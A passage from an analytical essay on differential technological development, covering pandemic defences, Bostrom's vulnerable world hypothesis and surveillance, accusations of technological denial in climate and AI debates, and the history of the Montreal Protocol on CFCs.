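One of Nielsen's suggestions is to tax dangerous AI systems in proportion to the harm they might do. The rate would be hard to set. Official American estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide were about $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and over $200 under President Biden, and the harm from a future AI system would be much harder to price. Nielsen still thinks governments could learn from narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

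### Clean air and fast vaccines

Buterin illustrates his approach with a story set in 2042. A virus appears that might once have been five times worse than Covid, but most people take no action at first because buildings already filter their air. Pocket testers beep when they detect the virus, and about 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks, and two months later the epidemic is over.

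The story doesn't explain who paid for the filters. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that somebody releases an engineered virus, and that each infected person would infect four others, always indoors. Filters prevent 75% of the infections in any building that has them, and masks and staying at home prevent 20% of the rest. If *s* is the share of infections that would otherwise happen in buildings with filters, each person infects

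4 × (1 − 0.75*s*) × 0.8

others. The table starts with 100 cases and assumes that each round of infections takes five days.

| Share of infections in buildings with filters | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round (day 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 11 million |
| Half | 2.0 | 100,000 |
| All | 0.8 | 11 |

The epidemic shrinks only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, which requires *s* to be above about 92%. Nearly every school, shop, bus and home would need filters, not just well-run offices.

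Even partial adoption of filters would leave more time to vaccinate people. If half the infections happened in filtered buildings, the round ending on day 50 would produce about 100,000 new cases, and the round ending on day 100 would produce about 100 million if there were still enough people to infect. Vaccinating people by day 50 instead of day 100 would therefore prevent almost all the harm.

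Suppose air filters cost an employer $100 per worker each year. They save the employer $60 in sick days from ordinary colds and flu, and the lower risk of an epidemic is worth $200 to everyone else. The filters are well worth having, but the employer would lose $40 by buying them. A subsidy of slightly more than $40, or a building code that required clean air, would lead the employer to buy them.

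Nobody can sell a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, so companies have little reason to keep spare vaccine factories ready. Somebody has to pay for those factories in advance, and governments are the most obvious candidates. Regulators would also have to decide beforehand how much testing an emergency vaccine needs, and enough people would have to be willing to take it.

Delaying the dangerous technology helps by shortening the period without protection. Suppose small groups will be able to make such a virus in five years, and the filters and vaccines will be ready in 15. If the chance of an attack is 2% in each of the ten years between, the chance of at least one is 18%. A five-year delay reduces this to 10%, and so does finishing the protection five years early. Doing both eliminates the unprotected period. But the delay doesn't reduce the risk if people respond by finishing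 the filters five years late.

One way to cause a delay is to make the ingredients harder to buy. Nielsen describes a consortium of companies that make DNA to order and account for about 80% of the market. They have voluntarily agreed to screen their customers and check orders against a list of dangerous pathogens. But somebody can buy from a company outside the consortium, and the checks are easy to evade.

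A list of the most dangerous pathogens could also help an attacker. The SecureDNA project has built a prototype that uses encryption to address some of these problems. Nielsen describes proposals under which the screening service could not read a customer's order and outsiders could not read the list.

### A world that defences cannot protect

Filters and vaccines can stop a virus, but in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom also considers inventions against which there may be no defence. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", an invention that destroys civilisation by default. The hypothesis is that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw one, and it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance are far stronger than they are now.

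His best-known thought experiment is "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with household ingredients. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Real nuclear bombs require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody could have known this before studying the physics.

Cremer and Kemp list easy nukes as one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. Another is a "safe first strike", in which a country can destroy its rivals without suffering for it. A third is "surprising strangelets", experiments that cause a catastrophe nobody foresaw or that seemed very unlikely. (A strangelet is a hypothetical particle that some people feared a collider might create.) In the last, many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe.

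Protective technology works best against many small harms, because people can switch to a substitute. It can also discourage a first strike if it helps enough of a country's weapons survive an attack. It does little about a disastrous experiment, which somebody has to stop beforehand. In 2002 Bostrom suggested a public watchdog that could order independent reviews of dangerous physics experiments. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, no defence could save a city once a bomb went off. Nielsen uses the term "dominant recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods of causing a catastrophe that are extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technology exists.

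Bostrom's remedy for such a world is to have everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that people can be caught before they act. Officials called "freedom officers" would monitor the recordings and could send drones or police, while AI watched the officers for abuse. Global governance would also be necessary, because one country that opted out could shelter the bomb-makers. This could be a world government, a sufficiently dominant power or very reliable cooperation between states.

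Bostrom describes what a vulnerable world would need and does not claim to know that ours is one. But he adds that in some scenarios the surveillance must exist before the dangerous invention does. People would then have to accept the surveillance without knowing whether they needed it.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that mass surveillance works, and they warn that aspiring autocrats could use Bostrom's argument to undermine democracy. Permanent tyranny would itself be a calamity, and a government that could watch everyone who opposed it might be very hard to remove.

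Even an honest and very accurate system would make serious mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are building bombs, and that the system detects 99% of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 100,000. It would accuse about 81,000 people, of whom about 80,000 would be innocent. It would also miss ten bomb-makers, who with easy nukes might be able to destroy ten cities.

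People monitoring for threats may also fail to recognise them. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century officer visiting the Manhattan Project, who would have no idea why anyone was processing so much uranium. The people responsible for protection can themselves be dangerous. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, came from an army researcher who worked on defences against biological weapons.

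Nielsen doesn't think this rules out all surveillance. He asks whether some form of it could prevent catastrophes while protecting liberal values, using safeguards such as warrants, encryption and institutions with reasons to expose each other's abuses. Screening DNA orders without revealing their contents to the screener is a small example. Nobody has shown that such surveillance would work for easy nukes, whose ingredients would be in every kitchen.

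### Can anyone choose the order?

Cremer and Kemp have two objections to the idea of controlling the order in which technologies are developed. They don't see how anyone could reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which unbuilt technologies will be riskier. They also question why precisely slowing some technologies and speeding up others, across the world, would be easier than banning the dangerous ones.

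Plenty of evidence supports the first objection. Sandberg recounts that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, thought it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen suspects that few people would now count this as protective work. He wonders whether people's lists of protective technologies mostly reflect whatever they are worried about at the time.

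Whether a technology favours offence or defence can also depend on who has it and what they intend. Nielsen notes that a missile shield, which looks defensive, could tempt its owner to attack first because the other side could no longer retaliate. Even a vaccine could help an army that planned to release the disease.

Safety technologies can also increase danger by making a product more attractive. If a device halves the risk of each use of a machine, but people use the machine three times as much, the total risk rises by 50%. Nielsen worries about this with AI, because making systems safer for customers also helps companies sell them and fund more powerful ones.

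Sandberg concedes that such predictions are often unreliable but argues that some are fairly easy. People can foresee a danger when it follows from a technology's defining feature, as with research to make a virus more contagious. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. This argument is a good defence of air filters, which work against many viruses and would make a poor weapon, but a weaker defence of long-range plans for AI. Nielsen recommends regularly reassessing whether work still counts as protective, with independent evaluations from a range of people.

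Sandberg also answers the second objection, arguing that stopping a technology requires everyone to hold back, while starting a protective project requires only one willing funder. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If 20 foundations each have a 5% chance of funding a valuable sensor, the chance that at least one funds it is also 64%.

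This shows only that protection is easier to start. One foundation can pay to invent a better filter, but it cannot install it in 92% of the places where people catch a virus. Slowing the dangerous technology has the same difficulties as a ban, because it also requires nearly everyone to comply.

None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but some worked much better than others. Sandberg finds that bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption but failed because code was too easy to copy.

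Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. A lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Similarly, a ban that delays a dangerous virus by five years could be very useful if people spend those years building defences. Cremer and Kemp's preferred remedy can therefore be part of the approach they criticise.

### Why it still needs government

Donors and companies can invent some defences without government help, and they can agree to limited restrictions, as the DNA companies did. But they cannot make every landlord install filters or every laboratory comply with a delay. Developing protection first is therefore mainly a way of choosing public policies, and it depends on governments to carry out many of them.

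Developing protective technology first favours different policies from those a government might otherwise choose. Sandberg thinks that speeding up technology may be politically easier than banning it, because researchers welcome new money and resist restrictions. That makes the approach more practical, but it also gives governments a reason to fund defences and neglect slowing the dangerous technology. In the virus example, if a government finished the protection five years early but did nothing to slow the danger, there would still be a 10% chance of an attack before the protection was ready.

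## The charge that faith in technology is a form of denial

A government that funds defences but never slows the danger may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that slowing it is impossible. Some critics argue more harshly that people who put their faith in technology are in denial. This charge is harder to prove than a policy mistake because it requires evidence of what people know and refuse to face.

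### Three kinds of denial

Denial means refusing to accept a risk, its seriousness or the need to act on it, despite available evidence. The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, distinguishes three kinds. In literal denial, people reject the fact itself, for example by claiming that there was no massacre. In interpretive denial, they accept that something happened but give it a milder meaning, as when officials call torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept the fact and its usual meaning, but not the need to respond. One of Cohen's examples is "Someone else will deal with it", which is roughly what people mean when they leave a danger to the engineers.

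Cohen encountered all three forms of denial in the 1990s, after working on research into the torture of Palestinian detainees in Israel. Some people said that no torture had happened, others that what happened was not really torture, and others that it was justified.

Cohen accepts that people often make such statements in good faith and that some are true. Strictly speaking, calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the speaker did know. The same words can therefore be denial from one person and an honest mistake from another. For example, imagine that a laboratory worker catches the virus she studies, and an inspector writes a report about it. The laboratory's director might respond in any of these ways:

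| The director's statement | Kind of denial, if the director knows better | When it would not be denial |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody here has caught the virus." | Literal | The report has not reached the director, or tests show that she caught it elsewhere. |
| "That was an exposure event, not an accident." | Interpretive | The strain was too weak to make anyone ill or to spread. |
| "It could have started an epidemic, but a vaccine is coming, so we needn't change anything." | Implicatory | The vaccine has passed its trials, and everyone at risk will have it before the next experiment. |

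The director is no longer ignorant after reading the report. If the director deliberately avoids reading it, Cohen would count that as denial too. Optimism is compatible with taking precautions, since a director can expect the vaccine to work and still repair the airlock. Someone who disagrees for good reasons responds to the evidence, for instance by having the strain tested.

Surveys are a poor way of telling these apart. *Climate change risk perception in the USA* cites a 2019 study as an example of optimism. In that study, 67% of Americans agreed that climate change was already happening, but 42% expected it to have little or no effect on them. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, as few as 9% might have held both views, because the 33% who did not agree could all be among the 42%. Some of that 9% may also have been right that climate change would have little effect on them.

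Denial is easier to recognise where the science is settled. Scepticism is a normal part of research, but *Mind the gap* lists conspiracy theories, fake experts, selective use of facts, extreme demands for proof and attempts to discredit scientists as typical of science denial.

### Accepting the science and postponing the response

Climate researchers have applied the idea of denial to people who accept the science. *From climate scepticism to discourses of delay in UK editorials* found that doubt about climate science faded from editorials between 2011 and 2021, while other justifications for inaction became more common. Some of these could be implicatory denial, but others may be fair questions, and a newspaper can ask who will pay for new boilers without denying anything.

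In *Beyond technofix*, the political theorists Dillet and Hatzisavvidou (2021) argue that faith in technology can itself be a form of denial. They criticize "ambient Prometheanism", the belief that people can overcome the ecological crisis with large, expensive, commercial technologies. The term refers to Prometheus, the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity, and "ambient" means that the belief runs through mainstream climate policy. They call it a denialism because it postpones deeper social change by treating the symptoms of the crisis instead of its causes, and because it shuts out alternatives by dismissing them as slow or backward.

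Some critics who make this charge cite the enthusiasm for electric cars, which they think update the American way of life when that way of life ought to change. They also argue that new sources of energy have historically added to the old ones instead of replacing them, so people burn more coal and oil than ever.

That history is a good argument for limiting coal and oil directly, but it is weaker evidence of denial. A minister who subsidises electric cars has accepted that warming is real and requires action. The minister may have considered deeper changes and concluded that voters would reject them, which could be mistaken but is not denial. It would be implicatory denial if the minister knew that the cars wouldn't be enough and carried on as though they would be. Dillet and Hatzisavvidou do not reject technology, but they want people to pay more attention to accidents and past mistakes,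 which they associate with Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, whose name means afterthought.

*Climate Denial as Alienation* (2024) lists "technological denialism" as one of four types of climate denial. Its main example is the $25 million prize that the businessman Richard Branson offered in 2007 for a way to remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The prize ended in 2019 without a winner. The paper treats it as a bet on a miracle that would leave the economic order unchanged, but a person can offer such a prize and also support a carbon tax. Showing that Branson was in denial would require evidence that he neglected or opposed emissions cuts because he expected someone to win.

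A history by McLaren and Markusson, described in *Life in the hole*, provides better evidence about the effect of such promises. It divides climate policy into five phases, each with its own way of expressing the goal and its own promised technologies. Governments moved from targets for cutting emissions to targets for atmospheric concentrations, carbon budgets and eventually temperature. In their account, the promises mainly led to delay instead of working machines.

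One would expect this if promises of a fix displaced policy, but also if governments never wanted to cut emissions and used whichever promise was available as an excuse. In the second case, taking the promises away would have changed little.

### Doubt as a political tool

People can also spread doubt about a danger because it benefits them. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled. According to *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, fossil-fuel companies later copied them by funding think-tanks and commentators who opposed the scientific consensus on warming. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, but the BBC took nearly 30 more years to tell its editors that balance did not require them to include outright deniers.

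In 2018 Baum asked whether scepticism about superintelligence could also be politicised, by which he meant voiced in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. AI companies might have large profits to protect from regulation. They could amplify the sincere doubts of the many computer scientists who remembered earlier periods when extravagant predictions had failed and funding had collapsed. The doubt would be hard to dispel, since nobody can study a superintelligence before one exists.

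Baum also noticed that the people best able to judge the danger often work on the technology. It is as if tobacco agronomists had been responsible for studying tobacco's effect on cancer.

Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities dismissed the risks. He also did not claim that the sceptics were wrong. Companies have since spent heavily on AI politics, but a company can oppose a law without disputing the danger.

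Baum pointed out that a company might also express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence draw governments' attention towards speculative future systems. On this view, people who warn of extinction may be neglecting the harm that AI already does.

### The techno-utopian approach

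Cremer and Kemp make a different charge. Researchers in what they call the techno-utopian approach take extinction seriously. Bostrom, the best known of them, has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives.

The approach combines three beliefs: that people may one day become beings with much longer and better lives, that the best future is the one with the most total happiness, and that the interests of the huge number of people who could exist in the future should often outweigh present needs. Bostrom therefore defines existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is close to the greatest possible control over nature. By this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe.

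| Charge | Does the accused accept the danger? | What the critics object to |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient Prometheanism | Yes | Postponing social change and dismissing alternatives |
| Politicised scepticism | Not in public | Spreading doubt to protect profits or reputations |
| Techno-utopian approach | Yes, and gives it enormous weight | Treating technological progress as unstoppable, and so recommending research instead of delay |

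The philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century. He acknowledges that slowing AI down could help, but his book *The Precipice* recommends alignment research. Cremer and Kemp ask why the book does not recommend a moratorium, transparency rules or surveys of what citizens want.

Critics are not sure whether people with faith in technology think dangerous technologies can't be stopped, or don't want to stop them because their ideal future depends on them. One could find out by asking these believers whether they would support a long pause if somebody showed that it could be enforced. Anyone who opposed a pause only because it seemed impossible should welcome the news. Further objections would suggest that they want the future the technology would bring.

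The charge fits some of these writers better than others. Bostrom's differential development includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, so he does not always prefer research to delay. Cremer and Kemp themselves call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers match only partly.

### Can people stop a technology?

Technological determinism is the view that technologies develop by a logic of their own that human choice can hardly alter. Bostrom's completion conjecture is more limited. It predicts that continued research will eventually give people every important basic capability, but not when or in what order.

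Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991. The example supports the conjecture, but it also shows that a useful machine can go unbuilt for well over a century. Nineteenth-century workshops could probably have made the parts accurately enough, so something other than technical difficulty caused the delay.

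Sandberg concedes that people will never build every possible machine, because time and materials are finite. The conjecture covers only important capabilities, and it does not require technology to have a will of its own. In a large enough population, someone will eventually want to build almost anything, and it is hard to stop everyone who tries.

Even if that is right, delay can be valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds a forbidden machine. The chance that it exists after *t* years is

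1 − 0.99ᵗ,

which is 63% after a century and more than 99.99% after a thousand years. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, these figures fall to about 10% and 63%. The machine would still arrive eventually, but most people alive today would never have to face it.

The calculation also assumes that the temptation to build the machine lasts. If the yearly chance that someone builds it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, because people lose interest or find something better, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 18%. Bostrom could answer that the alternative would provide the same capability. But the alternative might be less dangerous, as solar power provides electricity without smoke.

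Some writers argue that competition makes technological development inevitable, since states that refuse a powerful weapon may lose to states that build it. Cremer and Kemp reply that history contains too many exceptions. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use, and governments have given up some military technologies, such as weather warfare. They add that scholars who study technology and society largely reject technological determinism.

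These exceptions disprove the claim that every useful technology arrives as soon as it can, but they are compatible with the completion conjecture, which sets no deadline and so allows for a few centuries of restraint. Without a deadline, the conjecture is also of little help to a government trying to judge whether a 20-year pause would work.

Cohen associates the phrase "there's nothing I can do about it" with denial, but he accepts that it is sometimes true. Someone who says it about AI or engineered viruses may be making an excuse or stating a fact, depending on whether people can control the technology.

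### Motives and arguments

A bad motive does not make a claim false. If a tobacco company had found a real error in a study of smoking, it would have been right, however much money it had at stake.

Both sides of a quarrel over Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* argued partly by questioning the other's motives, which is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk then writing as Phil Torres, attacked the book's chapter on existential threats and suggested that its errors might be deliberate. Pinker's reply, "A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on *Enlightenment Now*" (*Why Evolution Is True*, 2019), called the word "denialism" a rhetorical trick that relied on the association with climate denial. He also accused Torres of trying to protect a career built on warnings about AI.

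Pinker made a better argument in the same reply. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, whereas the existential threat from AI was hypothetical and, he said, most AI researchers dismissed it. It is hard to accuse someone of denying the evidence when experts don't agree on what it shows. But the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in 2026 took the chance of an AI catastrophe seriously, which makes Pinker's argument harder to defend today, although the threshold for catastrophe was far short of extinction.

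Many people who doubt regulation also accept the danger, as Kurzweil did. *Climate futures* quotes a biologist who takes climate change seriously but has more hope in companies' greed than in their altruism, expecting profits to push them to invest in solutions. Others trust technology and government together. Olsen and Andersen (2025) argue that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, a famous critic of environmentalists, represents a kind of Prometheanism that relies on public policy and state investment.

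*Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* describes how optimists and pessimists about climate technology also disagree about speed. Optimists expect sudden advances because technology has often developed that way. Pessimists answer that low-carbon technologies have not yet cut emissions much and are not improving fast enough. People can make progress on this disagreement by measuring costs and emissions, without accusing anyone of denial.

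### Alarm and fatalism

Pinker also argues, in a 2018 essay adapted from his book, that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist helped set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of weapons that Iraq might be developing served to justify the invasion of 2003. People can worry about only so many things, so he thinks far-fetched dangers distract them from climate change and nuclear war, which he considers real and far from solved.

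His greatest concern is fatalism, because people who think humanity is doomed have little reason to give anything up to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. In the *McGill News* article "It's not as bad as you think," he adds that people who see their institutions as beyond repair may want to destroy them.

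Torres replied that fear can also motivate people, and that writers on existential risk often stress hope. Torres's own fear of extinction had led to a career studying how to prevent it. The psychiatrist Eric Chivian (2018) made the related objection that people who don't recognise a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it.

The 2013 survey does not show that warnings made people give up, because people who already felt helpless may have been more willing to believe in doom. Torres's experience is a single case, and Torres was unusually interested in the subject. A better test would be to give similar people different warnings and record what they did over the following months.

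Pinker admits that feelings are irrelevant if the risks are real. Fatalism is therefore a reason to choose warnings carefully and explain what people can do, but not evidence that a danger is small.

Pinker relies partly on the Y2K bug for this. Many computers stored years as two digits, and experts feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong, and Pinker points out that this was also true in many countries and small businesses that had not prepared. This is useful evidence because it suggests what would have happened without the repairs. Torres objected that the news report Pinker cited also found legitimate concerns and credited the repair work with helping financial markets to reopen quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Some of those who did nothing may also have used software that others had fixed.

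Pinker likens the threat of destruction by AI to the Y2K bug. He doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. But this assumes that every developer tests carefully and that the tests reveal the danger, and a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Faith in government

People can trust a government's promises as uncritically as an engineer's. *Climate Denial as Alienation* uses the term "gradualist denialism" for plans that would not end greenhouse gas emissions within two or three decades, including most proposals to phase out fossil fuels through carbon prices. The paper cites a UN estimate that the world would warm by 2.5 to 2.9°C by 2100 even if governments fully carried out their policies under the Paris Agreement. A minister who knew this and still told voters that the agreement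 had solved the problem would be in denial, or lying. So would a regulator who called a factory safe because of inspections they knew nobody was doing.

But the paper's definition is too broad. It covers many worried environmentalists, and a separate passage adds people who romanticise life before industry. An economist who has considered the alternatives may support a carbon price as the fastest measure that voters will accept. Calling this denial puts the economist in the same category as the American congressman who suggested that rocks falling into the sea were making it rise.

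### Evidence that would justify the charge

To show that a particular person or organisation is in denial about a technological danger, a critic needs evidence of three things:

1. Strong evidence of the danger, or of the need to act, had reached them, or they had deliberately avoided it.
2. They rejected or ignored it without a serious answer.
3. If they accepted the danger but did nothing, they knew of a useful step that they could have taken at a reasonable cost.

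The last condition is looser than Cohen's. He speaks of rationalisation when people know what they should do, have the means and face no risk. Hardly any policy on climate or AI is free of risk, so under his version the charge would apply to almost no one.

ExxonMobil meets the first two conditions. In Baum's account, the company's scientists confirmed climate science while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. An AI company would meet them if its researchers had recorded dangerous behaviour in a model and its lobbyists told legislators there was no evidence of it. Opposing a law or making money from the technology would not be enough.

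The case against Andreessen is less clear. His argument that AI won't decide to kill people because it isn't alive is poor, but that doesn't show he refused to consider the evidence. A critic would have to show that he understood the replies and ignored them.

Optimism is especially hard to tell from denial when someone expects a fix that never arrives. According to CUSP's *Climate denial and the defence of modernity*, people who deny environmental limits tend to believe that human ingenuity is inexhaustible. No delay can disprove this belief, because a solution could still come later.

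A forecast with a date is easier to test. Suppose a company considers two estimates equally likely: a safety fix has either a 50% or a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of five years passing without the fix is about 3% under the higher estimate and 77% under the lower one. If that happens, the company's confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50% to about 4%. If the company still tells regulators that the fix will probably arrive within a year, and cannot point to new progress, optimism is no longer a good explanation for its forecast.

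## Regulating products and facilities: ozone, nuclear power and aviation

The dispute over the ozone layer began in 1974, when scientists predicted a harm that nobody had yet seen and manufacturers answered that the evidence was too weak. The disputes over climate and AI began in much the same way, but the ozone dispute is old enough for us to find out who was right. Governments dealt with the danger to the ozone layer by getting rid of the product, whereas regulators of nuclear power and aviation have tried to make a dangerous product safe enough to keep.

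### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are neither flammable nor poisonous, so manufacturers had used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They are also so stable that they drift intact up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up.

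The United States ended the use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Banning this one use did little more than delay the growth of world production. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, production dipped, then began climbing again in the early 1980s. By 1985 it had reached 2.28 billion pounds (about a million tonnes) a year, roughly 70% of it from outside the United States.

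The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by campaigners, says the company started an industry lobby group in 1980 and suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president. As late as 1987, DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

Unilateral American rules would not have bound DuPont's foreign rivals. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests shaped the international rules, along with the threat of domestic regulation and the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

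Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required industrial countries to halve their CFC production over about ten years. In March 1988, a scientific review found that CFCs had probably thinned the ozone layer by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986, and within about a week DuPont decided to stop making them. Governments then tightened the treaty several times, and since 2010 it has forbidden every country to make CFCs for uses in which they escape into the air.

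Poorer countries had little reason to join the Montreal Protocol at first, because they had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and the substitutes would cost them more. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of converting factories and equipment and has since committed more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

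Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could lose both its suppliers and its export customers. This disadvantage grew as more countries joined, whereas in most races those who take precautions fall behind those who don't.

### Which came first, the substitutes or the rules?

If companies already had good substitutes in 1987, the treaty may only have sped up a change they were about to make. A critic of Parson's work on the ozone negotiations, quoted in the blog post *Lost in ozone again* (2011), makes roughly this case. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and had patented a way of making it by 1980. HFC-134a is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine and so does not deplete ozone.

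But turning a patent into a product takes a long time. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials thought alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. DuPont was then faster than that. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* says that DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and that the company introduced its first HFC refrigerants in 1991.

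Other companies joined the search for CFC substitutes. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a "very hot race" that the treaty had helped to start. At Petroferm, a Florida firm, a chemist who had previously worked mostly on petroleum was developing a solvent to replace CFCs.

The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, finds that the treaty increased both science and innovation on alternatives to CFCs. In an earlier draft, Dugoua compares molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the replacements rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500%, relative to the comparison group. Dugoua therefore rejects the common story that substitutes were readily available.

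A general boom in chemistry would have lifted both groups, so it cannot explain the gap. The ozone hole might explain part of it. Scientists reported the hole only two years before the treaty, and it would have alarmed chemical companies even if there had been no treaty.

Still, the two accounts fit together fairly well. DuPont knew of a suitable molecule for a decade without bringing it to market, presumably because CFCs were cheaper and few customers would pay extra for a refrigerator when everyone would share the benefit to the ozone layer. Once governments were going to remove CFCs from the market, the molecule was worth developing. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division saw "an opportunity for a billion-pound market" (pounds in weight). Maxwell and Briscoe add that CFCs were becoming less profitable anyway.

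The early research made the rules affordable to comply with, and it became profitable because of them. Engineering alone is enough only if people adopt a fix without being compelled to, and for most uses of CFCs they had not done so.

### What the treaty prevented

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate a world without regulation, assuming that production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974. The simulated world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer across the northern middle latitudes.

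Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds fairly steady until the early 2050s, then collapses to almost nothing within about six years, so monitoring that layer alone would have given little warning. The collapse begins once the air there has cooled enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Losing ozone cools the air further, which speeds up the loss.

The 3% growth rate looks cautious, since Newman and colleagues note that CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year up to 1974. But they also assume that nobody discovers the danger, so their comparison removes the 1974 warning and the spray-can bans as well as the treaty.

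Growth of 3% a year would also make production in 2065 almost 15 times what it was in 1974. Shortly before 2040, the global average ozone level in the simulation falls below the level scientists use to define the Antarctic ozone hole. People would surely have acted by then, so the 67% figure overestimates what the treaty alone prevented. Acting late would still have allowed serious damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

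The ozone layer is recovering slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole formed. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

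The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that helps to measure the hole, attributes its size in 2026 to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. It could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting chemical as in 2000.

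### Illegal factories

A treaty also has to cope with violations. Around 2013, emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, unexpectedly began to rise. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected plumes of the gas. Nature Asia reports that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this at 40–60% of the global increase, which leaves about half unexplained.

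According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen to their earlier level or slightly below it.

About six years passed between the first increase and the return to normal. This was reasonably good, because the ozone layer responds to chemicals that have built up over decades, so a few years of cheating probably did not delay its recovery much. Scientists could also find the source because CFC-11 drifts on the wind and nobody can hide it once it has escaped, whereas a secret laboratory might not release anything that can be traced this way.

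### Substitutes that did harm

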